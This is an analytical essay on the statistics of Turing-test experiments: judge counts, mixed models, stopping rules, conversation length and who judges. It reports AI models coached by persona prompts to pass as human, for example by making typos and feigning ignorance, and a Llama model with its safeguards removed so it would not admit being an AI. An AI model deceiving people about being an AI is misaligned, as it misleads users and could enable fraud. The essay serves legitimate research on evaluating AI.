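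A judge's extra time is better spent testing other machines, as in the 2014 contest and the three-party study. Each machine then gets one verdict per judge, so there is no loss of effective sample size. Comparisons between machines also become slightly more precise, because a gullible judge raises both machines' scores and the effect largely cancels out in the difference. If every judge meets both machines once and the correlation between the two verdicts is 0.1, the variance of the difference is 10% smaller than with separate groups of judges.

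### Human witnesses, sessions and prompts

In a three-party Turing test, each judge compares the machine with a human witness, and one dull or uncooperative witness can let the machine win several games. If 100 judges all compared a machine with the same volunteer, the result would be a fairly precise comparison with that volunteer but a poor one with people in general. The design effect formula also applies to human witnesses, with *m* as the number of games per witness.

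*Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor* (Lortie and Guitton, 2011) shows how much judges can disagree about a single witness. Lortie and Guitton found nine people in the Loebner Prize transcripts whom at least one judge had taken for a machine. Judges called these people machines in 16 of their 57 conversations (28%) and human in the other 41. All nine got mixed verdicts; one, for instance, seemed human to five judges and mechanical to three. Lortie and Guitton concluded that humanness is partly "in the eye of the beholder". Their figures can't be used to estimate *r*, because they leave out everyone whom all the judges recognised as human, and those people are needed to measure how much witnesses differ.

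In the three-party study, each participant was a human witness in four games. About a quarter of the games involved GPT-4.5 with a persona, so a typical person faced it about once, though some never did and a few did two or three times. If *r* for witnesses is 0.1, the design effect is less than 1.1, which makes little difference.

Verdicts from the same session can also be correlated, because people who take part on the same afternoon may share a slow connection or a chatty organiser. The 2014 contest had six sessions of five judges, and a correlation of 0.05 within sessions would have meant that its 30 verdicts carried only as much information as 25 independent ones. Eugene had one or two successes in every session, which shows no sign of such a correlation, but six sessions are too few to rule it out.

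The machine's instructions are a more serious limit. A persona prompt is one of countless possible prompts, and GPT-4.5's overall fooling rate was 73% with a persona and about 36% without. Suppose that fooling rates varied across sensible personas with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A test of one persona would then estimate the model's average rate across personas with a standard error of at least ten points, however many judges took part. Testing five personas would lower that minimum to about 4.5 points. An experimenter who tests one prompt can avoid the problem by claiming a result for that prompt only.

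### Mixed models

Averaging each judge's verdicts works when judges are the only source of dependence. When the same judges and the same human witnesses turn up in different combinations, researchers usually fit a mixed model, which estimates all the sources of variation together. For a three-party test it could look like this:

log-odds that the judge picks the machine = β(machine) + *u*(judge) + *v*(human witness) + *w*(session)

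The log-odds of a rate *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so adding effects can't produce a rate above 100%. Each machine has a fixed effect β, which the experimenter wants to know. The other three terms are random effects. The model treats each judge's *u* as a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates its width, and does the same for witnesses and sessions. If judges differ a lot, the interval for β widens.

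Studies of how people interact with language models already use this method. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) has 29,140 data points, one for each combination of a participant, a model and a question. Its statistical model has a fixed effect for each language model and random effects for participants and questions, and the estimated variances give separate correlations for participants and questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on how people revise their estimates after seeing a language model's answer, has a preregistered second analysis that uses a mixed model with one random effect for repeated answers by the same person and another for repeated use of the same question.

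It may take more than one number to describe how each judge differs from the others. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) analyses 6,178 choices by 608 people about whether to have a chat, the length of which varied from choice to choice. When the model let people differ only in their general willingness to chat, the estimated variation between them was zero. The model fitted the data far better when it also let them differ in how strongly they reacted to the length.

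The same thing could easily happen in a two-party test where half the witnesses are machines. A perfect judge calls half of the witnesses human, and so does a judge who tosses a coin. These two judges would be identical in a model that allows only for each judge's general tendency to say "human". The model needs a second random effect for each judge's skill, which is how much the judge's answers change when the witness is human.

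According to Kabbach, the habit of treating individual differences as error around a true average goes back to the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, who borrowed it from the way astronomers combined measurements of stars. A mixed model is still centred on the average, but it also estimates how much individuals vary around it.

If each judge gives a single verdict, the model can't separate an unusual judge from an unlucky game. Three prompts or six sessions are too few to estimate a variance reliably. Some results are clear without the model, though. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4.5's score among students was 3.86 standard errors above chance, a value that follows from its 74 wins and 33 losses if every game is independent. A design effect of 2 would reduce it to 2.7, which is still significant.

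### 72,191 verdicts from 1,916 people

The largest recent example of repeated judging is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026). It reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, or about 38 tests per judge. Most of these tests involved no conversation. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the researchers first collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Judges then saw one answer at a time, such as a caption for a photograph, and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. Half of the answers came from humans. In the conversation task, judges read all or part of a finished conversation and classified both speakers.

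The table gives the share of answers that judges took for human.

| Task | Human answers | AI answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 54% | 13 |
| Word associations | 58% | 53% | 5 |
| Conversations | 66% | 53% | 13 |
| Naming the main colour of an image | 55% | 39% | 16 |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 13 |

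On all six of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, judges took real people to be human more often than they did machines. For captions and conversations, the gap was 13 points, the same as the gap between GPT-4 and the human baseline in Jones and Bergen's two-party study. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current AI is close to passing these tests. Judges did find the tasks hard, and simple computer classifiers did better than people on most of them.

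Does the gap survive once dependence is taken into account? The preprint's section on statistics lists only t-tests and a two-way analysis of variance, and the results add permutation tests. The main text describes no adjustment for repeated verdicts by the same judge. For conversations, 504 judges gave 11,265 responses, about 22 each. The researchers had collected 510 conversations of standard length, so each one also received about 22 responses if they were spread evenly. With a correlation of 0.1 for judges and another 0.1 for conversations, the design effect is

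1 + 21 × 0.1 + 21 × 0.1 = 5.2

The 11,265 responses then carry about as much information as 2,150 independent ones. That is still far more than most Turing tests have, and the 13-point gap is still about six standard errors from zero. Ignoring dependence makes weak differences look significant, so it is a bigger problem for comparisons between small subgroups than for the main result. It can't explain why the researchers found no significant effect of the judges' sex or education, because correcting for dependence would have made those differences even less significant.

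The choice of machines matters more than the number of judges. Judges took one captioning system's output for human in 63% of cases and another's in 40%, so a different selection of systems could have moved the average of 54% by several points. The conversation partner also mattered. Judges took the chatbot Blenderbot for human 67% of the time when it was talking to another AI, but only 49% when it was talking to a person. A standard error based on thousands of verdicts doesn't include either source of variation.

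In the part of the study closest to Turing's game, twenty people used a phone app in which a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5 at the same time. They completed only ten conversations, with an average of 2.5 exchanges, and the judges were right every time. In three of the ten, the human was pretending to be the AI, so the machine was trying to pass for human in only seven. With no mistakes in seven games, the exact 95% interval for the fooling rate is 0% to 41%. The study included more than 72,000 tests, but these were its only live games with GPT-3.5, and they were too few to rule out that it would reach Turing's 30%.

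Zhang and colleagues later ran 188 more live trials with 28 judges, using a Llama model with its safeguards removed so that it would not admit to being an AI. These judges did make mistakes. With almost seven trials per judge and *r* = 0.1, the trials are equivalent to about 120 independent verdicts, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### When to stop

All these calculations assume that the experimenter fixes the number of verdicts beforehand. Checking the results as they come in, and stopping when they seem clear, raises the chance of a false positive with each look. Suppose the judges are guessing, and an experimenter runs an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level after every 100 verdicts. The chance of at least one significant result is about 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty.

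Organisers can exploit a plain pass mark just as easily. With 30 judges, a machine with a true rate of 20% has a 6% chance of scoring above 30%. If the organisers also check after 10 and 20 judges and announce a pass as soon as the score is above 30%, that chance rises to 17%. For a machine with a true rate of 25%, the chance rises from 20% to 35%. There is no sign that anyone did this in 2014, but organisers who publish only the final score should say when they decided on the number of judges.

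Checking the results early helps the machine even more if the rule is that it passes unless judges do significantly better than chance. Early results are almost never significant, so an experimenter who stops at the first non-significant result will usually stop at the first check and pass the machine.

Researchers who need to check the results before an experiment ends can plan for it. With five equally spaced looks, the Pocock design keeps the overall error rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each look. Its maximum sample is about 23% larger than that of a single test with the same 80% power, though the experiment will often finish sooner. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires very strong evidence at the early looks and a p-value below about 0.04 at the last, and its maximum sample is only about 3% larger than the single test's. Drug trials use such rules so that doctors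 can stop giving patients a harmful treatment. There is rarely such a good reason to stop a Turing test early, and most would do better with a fixed sample size.

A preregistered stopping rule has to count judges as well as verdicts, and it should specify which judges and games the experimenter will exclude. Jones and Bergen aimed for 100 games per group after exclusions. The excluded games included those that ended before the witness had sent a message. With such a target, an experimenter who chose the exclusions after seeing the verdicts could remove inconvenient games and recruit more participants to replace them.

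Researchers can legitimately run a second study after seeing the results of the first if the two are kept separate. Jones and Bergen analysed the students' games before they began the study of online workers, then reported a result for each group. If they had added online workers only because the students' result was disappointing, and tested the combined total as though they had planned it, the second study would have been another look at the same data.

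An experimenter can also decide to continue until the 95% interval is narrower than, say, five points either way, with the judge as the unit of analysis. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of judges and how much they differ, and only slightly on how well the machine is doing, so the experimenter has little opportunity to stop when the results happen to look favorable.

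## How long the conversation lasts

More judges make a fooling rate more precise, but the rate itself depends on how long each judge can ask questions. Almost any chatbot can answer a greeting convincingly, so a judge who has to decide after one "hello" can only guess. A fooling rate has no clear meaning without the length of the conversation, because 33% after five minutes is a different result from 33% after an hour.

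### What fitted into five minutes in 2014

The judges at the Royal Society divided their five minutes between two witnesses, which left about two and a half minutes for each. In the ten transcripts that Warwick and Shah published, the judges sent an average of 5.8 messages to Eugene (between four and nine) and 4.6 to the human (between three and six). Many of these messages were not questions. For example, Judge 12 sent the human a greeting and four remarks about the weather.

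The time limit also favoured faster replies. Eugene usually replied within ten seconds and answered every message. The humans took longer (one woman needed 83 seconds to describe her exam results), and in eight of the ten games time ran out before the human had answered the judge's last message. That left fewer than four complete exchanges with the human per game. These are the games in which Eugene escaped detection, so the judges in the other 20 may have asked more questions. Warwick and Shah accept that a longer test might be stronger, but they kept to five minutes because Turing had specified that length.

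The five-minute games of Jones and Bergen were no richer. The median conversation had eight messages, or about four exchanges with each witness.

### A model of evidence per exchange

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much length could matter. Suppose that each exchange gives the judge a noisy impression of how human the witness is, and that the human scores higher on average than the machine by *d* standard deviations of a single impression. After *k* exchanges with each witness, the judge adds up the impressions and picks the witness with the higher total as the human.

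The human's total is then *kd* higher on average. There are 2*k* impressions and each contributes a variance of 1, so the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of √(2*k*). The judge is right whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

accuracy = Φ( *kd* / √(2*k*) ) = Φ( *d*√(*k*/2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. In a forced choice, the fooling rate is one minus the accuracy.

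With *d* = 0.2, a judge is right 56% of the time after a single exchange, which is little better than guessing. The second column of the table shows how this percentage changes with more exchanges.

| Exchanges with each witness | Fooling rate, *d* = 0.2 | Fooling rate, *d* = 0.1 | Fooling rate, *d* = 0.2, correlated impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 39% | 44% | 40% |
| 16 | 29% | 39% | 36% |
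| 64 | 13% | 29% | 34% |
| 256 | 1% | 13% | 33% |

The machine in the second column passes a 30% mark if the organisers stop after 13 exchanges and fails if they allow 14. The third column describes a better machine, which reveals half as much per exchange, and its fooling rate takes four times as many exchanges to fall to the same levels. A fooling rate of 39% could therefore come from the better machine in a longer test or the worse one in a shorter test.

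Longer conversations can also partly make up for having fewer judges. Against the machine in the second column, showing with 80% power that judges do better than chance takes 123 verdicts after four exchanges, 32 after 16, and about ten after 64. The total number of exchanges is roughly the same in each case.

The weakest assumption is that each exchange gives the judge new evidence. If a witness's dry humour seems human to a judge in the first minute, it will probably still seem human in the tenth. The last column allows for this by assuming a correlation of 0.1 between a judge's impressions of the same witness and dividing *k* by the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.1. The fooling rate then levels off at about 33%, so this machine passes a 30% mark however long the conversation lasts.

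### Ten million two-minute games

The largest set of very short games comes from a guessing game that AI21 Labs put online in 2023. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. A player chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so a chat usually had four or five messages from each side.

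Players recognised bots 60% of the time and people 73% of the time. Because this was a two-party test, the bots' fooling rate of 40% should be compared with the 73% rate at which people were judged human. That gap of 33 points is large, although Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% figure as not much higher than chance. Under the model, the two rates imply a *d* of about 0.4 per exchange, twice the value in the second column of the table. This estimate is rough because it averages over many bots and treats all players as equally skilled.

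The published percentages imply that about four in ten games, or some four million, involved a bot. If these games were independent, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 0.05 percentage points. Rounding to a whole percentage can introduce an error ten times as large.

The number applies much more narrowly than its precision suggests. It covers a particular mixture of bots, some of which left the chat when a player was offensive, and people who chose to play an online game. Many players pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by humans. That probably lowered the human baseline. The games also lasted only two minutes, and another ten million of them would not show what happens in longer conversations. Jannai and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including the short chats, and note that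 Turing had assumed five minutes.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen tested the objection about length by repeating their three-party experiment with a limit of 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges could no longer end a game early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages, or about 11 exchanges with each witness.

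| Machine | 5 minutes, online workers | 15 minutes, online workers | 95% interval at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 89 of 150 (59%) | 51% to 67% |
| Llama with persona | 90 of 139 (65%) | 84 of 151 (56%) | 48% to 63% |
| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27%) | 16 of 95 (17%) | 11% to 26% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that both language models passed again. Their evidence is stronger than the judges' failure to beat chance alone, because both models also pass a non-inferiority test with a ten-point margin (the 90% intervals start at 53% for GPT-5 and 49% for Llama). Giving judges 15 minutes for a conversation therefore did not make the models fail.

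Length may still make a difference. Llama and ELIZA both did about ten points worse in the longer games than in the five-minute games. Neither drop is significant alone (p = 0.11 for Llama and 0.10 for ELIZA), but chance would rarely produce two such drops together (p = 0.03). The two lengths were not assigned at random, so the drops might be due to the longer games, the different volunteers, the later date or the rule against finishing early.

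The simple model fits the results for ELIZA well but those for Llama badly. It predicts that going from four exchanges to 11 would reduce ELIZA's fooling rate from 27% to 16%, and the observed rate was 17%. Online workers preferred Llama to real people, so *d* was negative, and more evidence should have strengthened their preference from 65% to 73%. Instead it weakened to 56%, a mismatch that would be unlikely if the model were right (p = 0.02). Perhaps Llama's slangy persona makes a good first impression that wears off. If so, even longer games might take Llama below 50%, but two lengths are too few to establish a trend.

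Jones and Bergen also looked for an effect of length within each experiment. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no detectable relationship with accuracy, either overall or for any of the machines. In the five-minute games, judges who took longer were slightly more accurate, but not significantly so (p = 0.17). Judges were more accurate in longer games against Llama (p = 0.01) and in shorter games against ELIZA (p = 0.04). The ELIZA result is probably because judges who spotted the machine quickly stopped early, while puzzled judges kept going. This problem affects all such comparisons when judges decide how long to talk.

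A proper test would assign the lengths at random. Detecting the modelled fall from 39% at four exchanges to 29% at 16 would take about 260 games at each length. Comparing four exchanges with 64 would take only about 35 at each, because the expected difference is much larger. But at the pace of the 15-minute study, each 64-exchange game would last almost an hour and a half.

### Why extra time may not help

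Many judges don't spend their time on questions that would expose a machine. Judges made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried "jailbreaks", messages meant to make a model abandon its instructions, but few people did either. A judge who asks about hobbies for five minutes and then about holidays for another ten is close to the case in the last column of the model's table.

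In the study by Jannai and colleagues, how often players recognised bots varied with the topic. Players who talked about personal relationships recognised them about 60% of the time, the same as everyone else, while those who discussed geopolitical conflicts did so 68% of the time. The figure was only 55% in chats where a player commented on spelling, apparently because players took mistakes as a sign of a human and the bots had instructions to make some. A longer chat gives a judge with a mistaken belief like this more misleading evidence.

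More skilled judges may gain much more from extra turns. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges. Each judge had to decide whether its partner was another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Gemini fooled Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, almost every time, whether Ministral had one turn or eight. The samples were small and the task differs from spotting a machine among humans, but the pattern is plausible. A good judge uses each answer to choose the next question, so the evidence can grow faster than in the simple model.

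We can infer little from these results about conversations that last hours or days. Judges had no clear advantage in the Finnish games of 30 to 100 minutes, while judges in New Zealand, who had no time limit, caught the machine in 36 of 37 games. The machines and prompts were so different that we can learn little about the effect of length by comparing the two. A long conversation also lets a judge ask new kinds of question, such as returning to a story from the day before, or teaching the witness a game and seeing whether it improves. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more would be more demanding and would better predict whether a model could keep up a long-running deception such as romance fraud.

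### Three judges and two hours each

In *Bet 1* (2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their test uses very few judges and very long conversations.

Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or machine and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges and have a median rank that equals or exceeds that of at least two of the humans.

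Three verdicts are very few. A machine with a true fooling rate *p* fools at least two of three judges with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. At a rate of 30%, this is 0.189 + 0.027, or about 22%. A real person whom two thirds of judges would call human would fail to convince at least two of three judges about a quarter of the time. If a computer fooled two of the three judges, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true fooling rate would run from 9% to 99%.

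The ranking makes the test stricter, but it also rejects good machines. If judges couldn't tell the computer from the three humans, they would rank the four candidates at random and call the lowest one a machine. The computer would then pass both parts 56% of the time, so even a perfect imitation would fail almost half of its trials.

Kurzweil's rules call for at least three trials per session but don't specify how to combine them. The next table shows how much the method matters if the trials are independent. The first row uses only the requirement to fool two judges, and the second uses both requirements.

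| Machine | Passes one trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least two of three | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fooling rate of 30% | 22% | 52% | 12% | 1% |
| Judges can only guess | 56% | 92% | 59% | 18% |

A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, has to settle the detailed procedure. It would be wise for the committee to decide how long each conversation lasts before anyone sees a result.

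Long interviews may compensate for having few judges. At the pace of the 15-minute games, two hours with a single witness allows about 175 exchanges. In the simple model with *d* = 0.2, and treating each verdict as a forced choice, the fooling rate after two hours would be about 3%, so the machine would almost never fool two judges out of three. If impressions are correlated, the fooling rate would still be 33%, and the machine would succeed in about a quarter of trials. Three judges are enough only if two hours of questioning makes it fairly obvious whether the witness is a machine, and nobody has yet tested that.

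The bet appears to be undecided. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) pointed out that Eugene's 2014 contest was not the test Kurzweil and Kapor had agreed on. Kurzweil also found the chatbot lacking. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games don't meet the terms either. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have put the chance that a computer will pass in time at 85%, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

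### Sampling the space of possible conversations

Even two-hour interviews cover almost none of the conversations a judge could have. If a judge could choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ different conversations. The philosopher Ned Block objected that a machine could pass the test without any intelligence by looking up a stored reply for every possible conversation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that the number of possible conversations rules this out, because no such table could fit in the universe once conversations reach a modest length. A machine that keeps replying sensibly must therefore have some general way of producing its replies.

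Shieber treated the test as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions. Each question might expose a bluff, so the chance of bluffing through all of them quickly becomes negligible as the questioner asks more. A machine with good replies stored for half of all possible conversations would get through 30 randomly chosen conversations less than once in a billion attempts.

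By the same reasoning, if a machine gets through 30 randomly chosen conversations without giving itself away, then with 95% confidence it would give itself away in fewer than 10% of all such conversations. After 300, the limit is 1%. These limits don't depend on how many conversations are possible, just as a pollster needs no more respondents for a country than for a large town.

But judges mostly make small talk rather than choosing at random from everything they could say, so the guarantee covers only the kinds of conversation they tend to have. If one conversation in 1,000 would expose the machine, there is a 74% chance that none of 300 games will do so, while a judge who knows the right question will expose it at once. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove a similar point with an extreme example, in which every genuine agent knows a password. An impostor without the password can answer everything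 else perfectly and still fail as soon as the judge asks for it.

They also note that nobody can test for complete indistinguishability, because there may be infinitely many contexts to check. Stevan Harnad's lifelong test comes close to requiring that standard. In *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025), a dialogue with the chatbot, Harnad calls this test "close enough" to settle whether a machine has a mind, though it would not explain why anything feels like something. Short chats can't be a random sample of a lifetime's conversation, because they leave out every question that depends on what the witness said an hour or a year before.

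## Who judges, and whom the machine is compared with

A fooling rate also depends on the people in the test. In the three-party study by Jones and Bergen, Llama with a persona prompt won 45% of its games against psychology students but 65% against online workers. The 19-point difference is about 3.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one this large only about once in 500 such comparisons. More games would not have removed the difference, because a larger sample from one group does not show what the rate would be in another.

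The combined rate of 56% depends on how many games each group played and doesn't describe either group. Three student games for every online game would have given a rate of 50%, and the opposite mix would have given 60%.

### Two groups in one study

All six machines did better against online workers, who chose the machine in 53% of their games, compared with 39% for students. Each group compared the machines with human witnesses from the same group, so the gap could come from the judges, the witnesses or both.

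Jones and Bergen suggest that students benefited from what they had in common. They could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. The model's prompt covered some of this, such as the current psychology courses, but couldn't cover everything. Age may also have mattered, because the students, who were 21 on average, presumably knew how young people like the persona write. The online workers were 39 on average, and many of them therefore had to compare an imitation of a teenager with a middle-aged person.

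The choice of questions probably explains less. Students asked more about logic and maths, while online workers more often asked about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo. But students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared. An experimenter could separate the other explanations by pairing some student judges with online workers as witnesses, and vice versa.

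### The average interrogator

Warwick and Shah took Turing's phrase "average interrogator" to call for a wide variety of people, young and old, male and female. They allowed experts, although Turing had wanted none on the jury. Jones and Bergen point out that Turing did not say which population he meant the interrogator to be average for.

An average can also hide a few people who are very good at the task. Suppose one person in 20 spots the machine in 95% of games and everybody else is right 47% of the time. Average accuracy is then 49%, so the machine passes.

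Short experiments are bad at finding talented judges. Jones and Bergen's participants judged up to four games each, and someone who guesses gets four out of four right one time in 16. If all 284 participants had played four games and guessed every time, about 18 of them would have had perfect scores. A researcher would have to test the high scorers again to see whether they could repeat their results.

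### Knowledge, practice and rewards

Jones and Bergen found no consistent evidence that people who know a lot about language models or often use chatbots are better judges. Neither trait predicted accuracy in both of the five-minute groups, and neither predicted it in the 15-minute games.

This is a null result, though, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Suppose the better-informed half of each group was ten percentage points more accurate than the other half. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts by the same judge, the difference would have been significant about 47% of the time among students and 57% among online workers. It would have been significant in both groups only about a quarter of the time.

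Other studies did find that familiarity with AI has an effect. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine? A Preliminary Turing Test for Speech-to-Speech Interaction*, asked people to listen to recorded conversations and say whether one of the speakers was a machine. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Younger people also did better, so part of the difference may be due to age.

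Zhao and colleagues found a narrower advantage. Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's written answer, but no better at picking out the human one, and they had no advantage with GPT-4. This seems to be because the useful clues had changed, and expertise of this kind goes out of date with each new model. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was a good clue. GPT-5's answers were no longer than human ones, but many judges still relied on length, while frequent users had switched to punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish GPT-5 from people.

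Much less is known about how training and rewards affect judges. Jones and Bergen gave their judges no feedback between games, and they leave questions about practice with feedback, payment for accuracy and recruiting experts in AI or psychology for future work. Li and colleagues awarded points for correct answers and published a leaderboard, but everybody played under the same rules, so their data can't show whether the points helped.

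### Questions that work and reasons that mislead

Half of Jones and Bergen's games included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 19% the judge asked whether the witness was human, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Judges were most accurate when they relied on other clues, such as whether a witness answered questions directly or didn't know something that any AI would know.

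In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen calculated the identification ratio separately for each kind of reason. It was −0.35 when judges relied on language, 0.14 when they looked for signs of a personal life, and 0.29 when they used what they knew about the abilities and limits of language models, though the last figure fell just short of statistical significance. Half of the judges started with language, which misled them most.

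In earlier sociological imitation games, both witnesses were people and one of them pretended to belong to a group. Language was the best clue, because the pretenders did not quite talk like members. ChatGPT could write colloquial Finnish, so relying on that clue led judges towards mistaking the machine for the human. People who are good at spotting human impostors may therefore be the wrong judges for a machine. Segersven and Henttonen also mention a Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

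The successful questions may not have caused the successes, because people who think of typing nonsense or trying a jailbreak may be more skilful judges anyway. Giving a list of such tricks to randomly chosen judges, but not the others, would show whether the tricks themselves help. If the list raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about 130 judges in each group would be enough to detect the improvement.

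### Instructions for the human witnesses

In a three-party test, the machine's score depends on the human witnesses it competes against. Suppose a machine beats attentive witnesses in 30% of games and bored ones in 60%. The same machine would win 33% of its games if one witness in ten were bored, and 45% if half were.

The organisers of the 2014 contest did little to motivate their human witnesses. According to Warwick and Shah, they asked the witnesses only to be themselves and not to give away their identity or personal information. They offered no payment and no incentive to behave in any particular way. Witnesses who followed the request about personal information would have avoided mentioning the memories and tastes that helped Finnish judges recognise people. Eugene talked freely about its guinea pig and its home city. Some witnesses did give personal details, such as their exam results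 or weight, but on average the humans wrote much less than the machines.

Judges sometimes mistook the human participants for machines even when they were being themselves. Judge 21 asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied that she had the same number as right hands. The judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Warwick and Shah think the joke counted against her, because they had previously noticed that judges associate humour with machines. In Eugene's 30 games, judges marked the real person as human only 23 times.

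Jones and Bergen gave both witnesses the aim of convincing the judge that they were human. The human witnesses received course credit or payment for taking part, and they judged other games, so they had some idea of what judges look for. But the persona prompt gave the machine coaching that the humans didn't get. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

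The Finnish witnesses had a different handicap. Each of them judged one game while answering questions in another, switching between the two on the same screen. They had minimal instructions, and their reward was a chance to win one of four €50 gift cards. ChatGPT had a full page of advice on how to seem human and did not have to judge a game at the same time.

The right instructions for the human witnesses depend on the claim being tested. Unrehearsed witnesses who make no special effort are a fair comparison if the question is whether people online can tell if they are chatting with a person or a machine. If the question is whether a machine can match people who are trying their best, the humans need the same coaching as the machine and a reward for winning. An experimenter could also give the persona prompt to a randomly chosen half of the human witnesses and measure how much the machine's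 advantage shrinks.

### What a 13-year-old from Odessa can get away with

Eugene's character gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot dodges 60% of questions and an ordinary adult dodges 5%. The chatbot is then 12 times as likely as the adult to dodge a question, and 144 times as likely to dodge two if the dodges are independent. If a 13-year-old with limited English dodges 30% of questions, the chatbot is only four times as likely as the child to dodge two, so the same replies are much weaker evidence that the judge is talking to a machine.

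Warwick and Shah reply that any machine needs a character of some sort, and that Eugene mostly did not reveal the basis of its own. The ten published transcripts support the second point. Eugene mentions Ukraine twice and its age of 13 once, but never both to the same judge, so it never gave a judge in those games enough information to make allowances for a Ukrainian child.

The persona may still have helped by leading judges to take Eugene's odd grammar as a sign of a foreigner instead of a machine. Of the six judges who marked it as human, four thought it was not a native English speaker, while only two described it as a teenager. The organisers had also told the judges that the hidden humans might include children, which made a childish witness more believable. Nobody ran the same program with an adult native speaker as its character, so the size of the persona's effect is unknown.

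An excuse for strange replies was more useful under the 2014 score sheet than it would be in a forced choice, because a judge who made allowances for Eugene could call both witnesses human. In a forced choice, where the judge must pick one witness as the human, an excuse can stop a strange reply from counting against the machine, but it can't make that reply more convincing than a good one from the other witness.

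GPT-4.5's persona resembled Eugene's in some ways. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* says the model was told to make typos, be bad at maths, know little and not try too hard. Jones and Bergen accept that style played a part in the result but argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain it, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in most games. This is a good argument as long as the real people made an effort.

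### The objections of Toby Ord and Gary Marcus

The best-known criticism of the 2025 result concerns these choices of people and instructions. After Jones and Bergen posted their preprint in March 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the bar "artificially low" in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. Marcus credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the fine print makes the paper less convincing.

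Marcus's first objection is that a machine that fools many people for a few minutes might not fool "a trained judge for hours". Jones and Bergen later added the 15-minute games, in which GPT-5 and Llama still passed. This partly answers the objection about time but not about training, because the judges were again ordinary online volunteers.

Testing Marcus's claim about training would not take many games. If trained judges can identify the human 80% of the time, 16 games with 16 different judges would have about an 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing. Even at several hours per game, this would be a small experiment compared with those researchers have already run.

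The second objection is that the models needed coaching. Marcus says that "ChatGPT straight from the box" lost to ELIZA. Judges took that model, GPT-4o, for the human in 27 of 125 games, and ELIZA in 31 of 133. The difference is under two percentage points, well within sampling error, so the two were roughly tied. GPT-4o still did poorly, and GPT-4.5 without a persona was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

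Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, including ELIZA, whose rules a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would say that it is an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then not need the prompt. But they agree that the models' dependence on the persona is a real limitation. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen says the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

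Newer models may have less of this problem. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona for the Finnish test, though that test was too small to show how well the persona worked.

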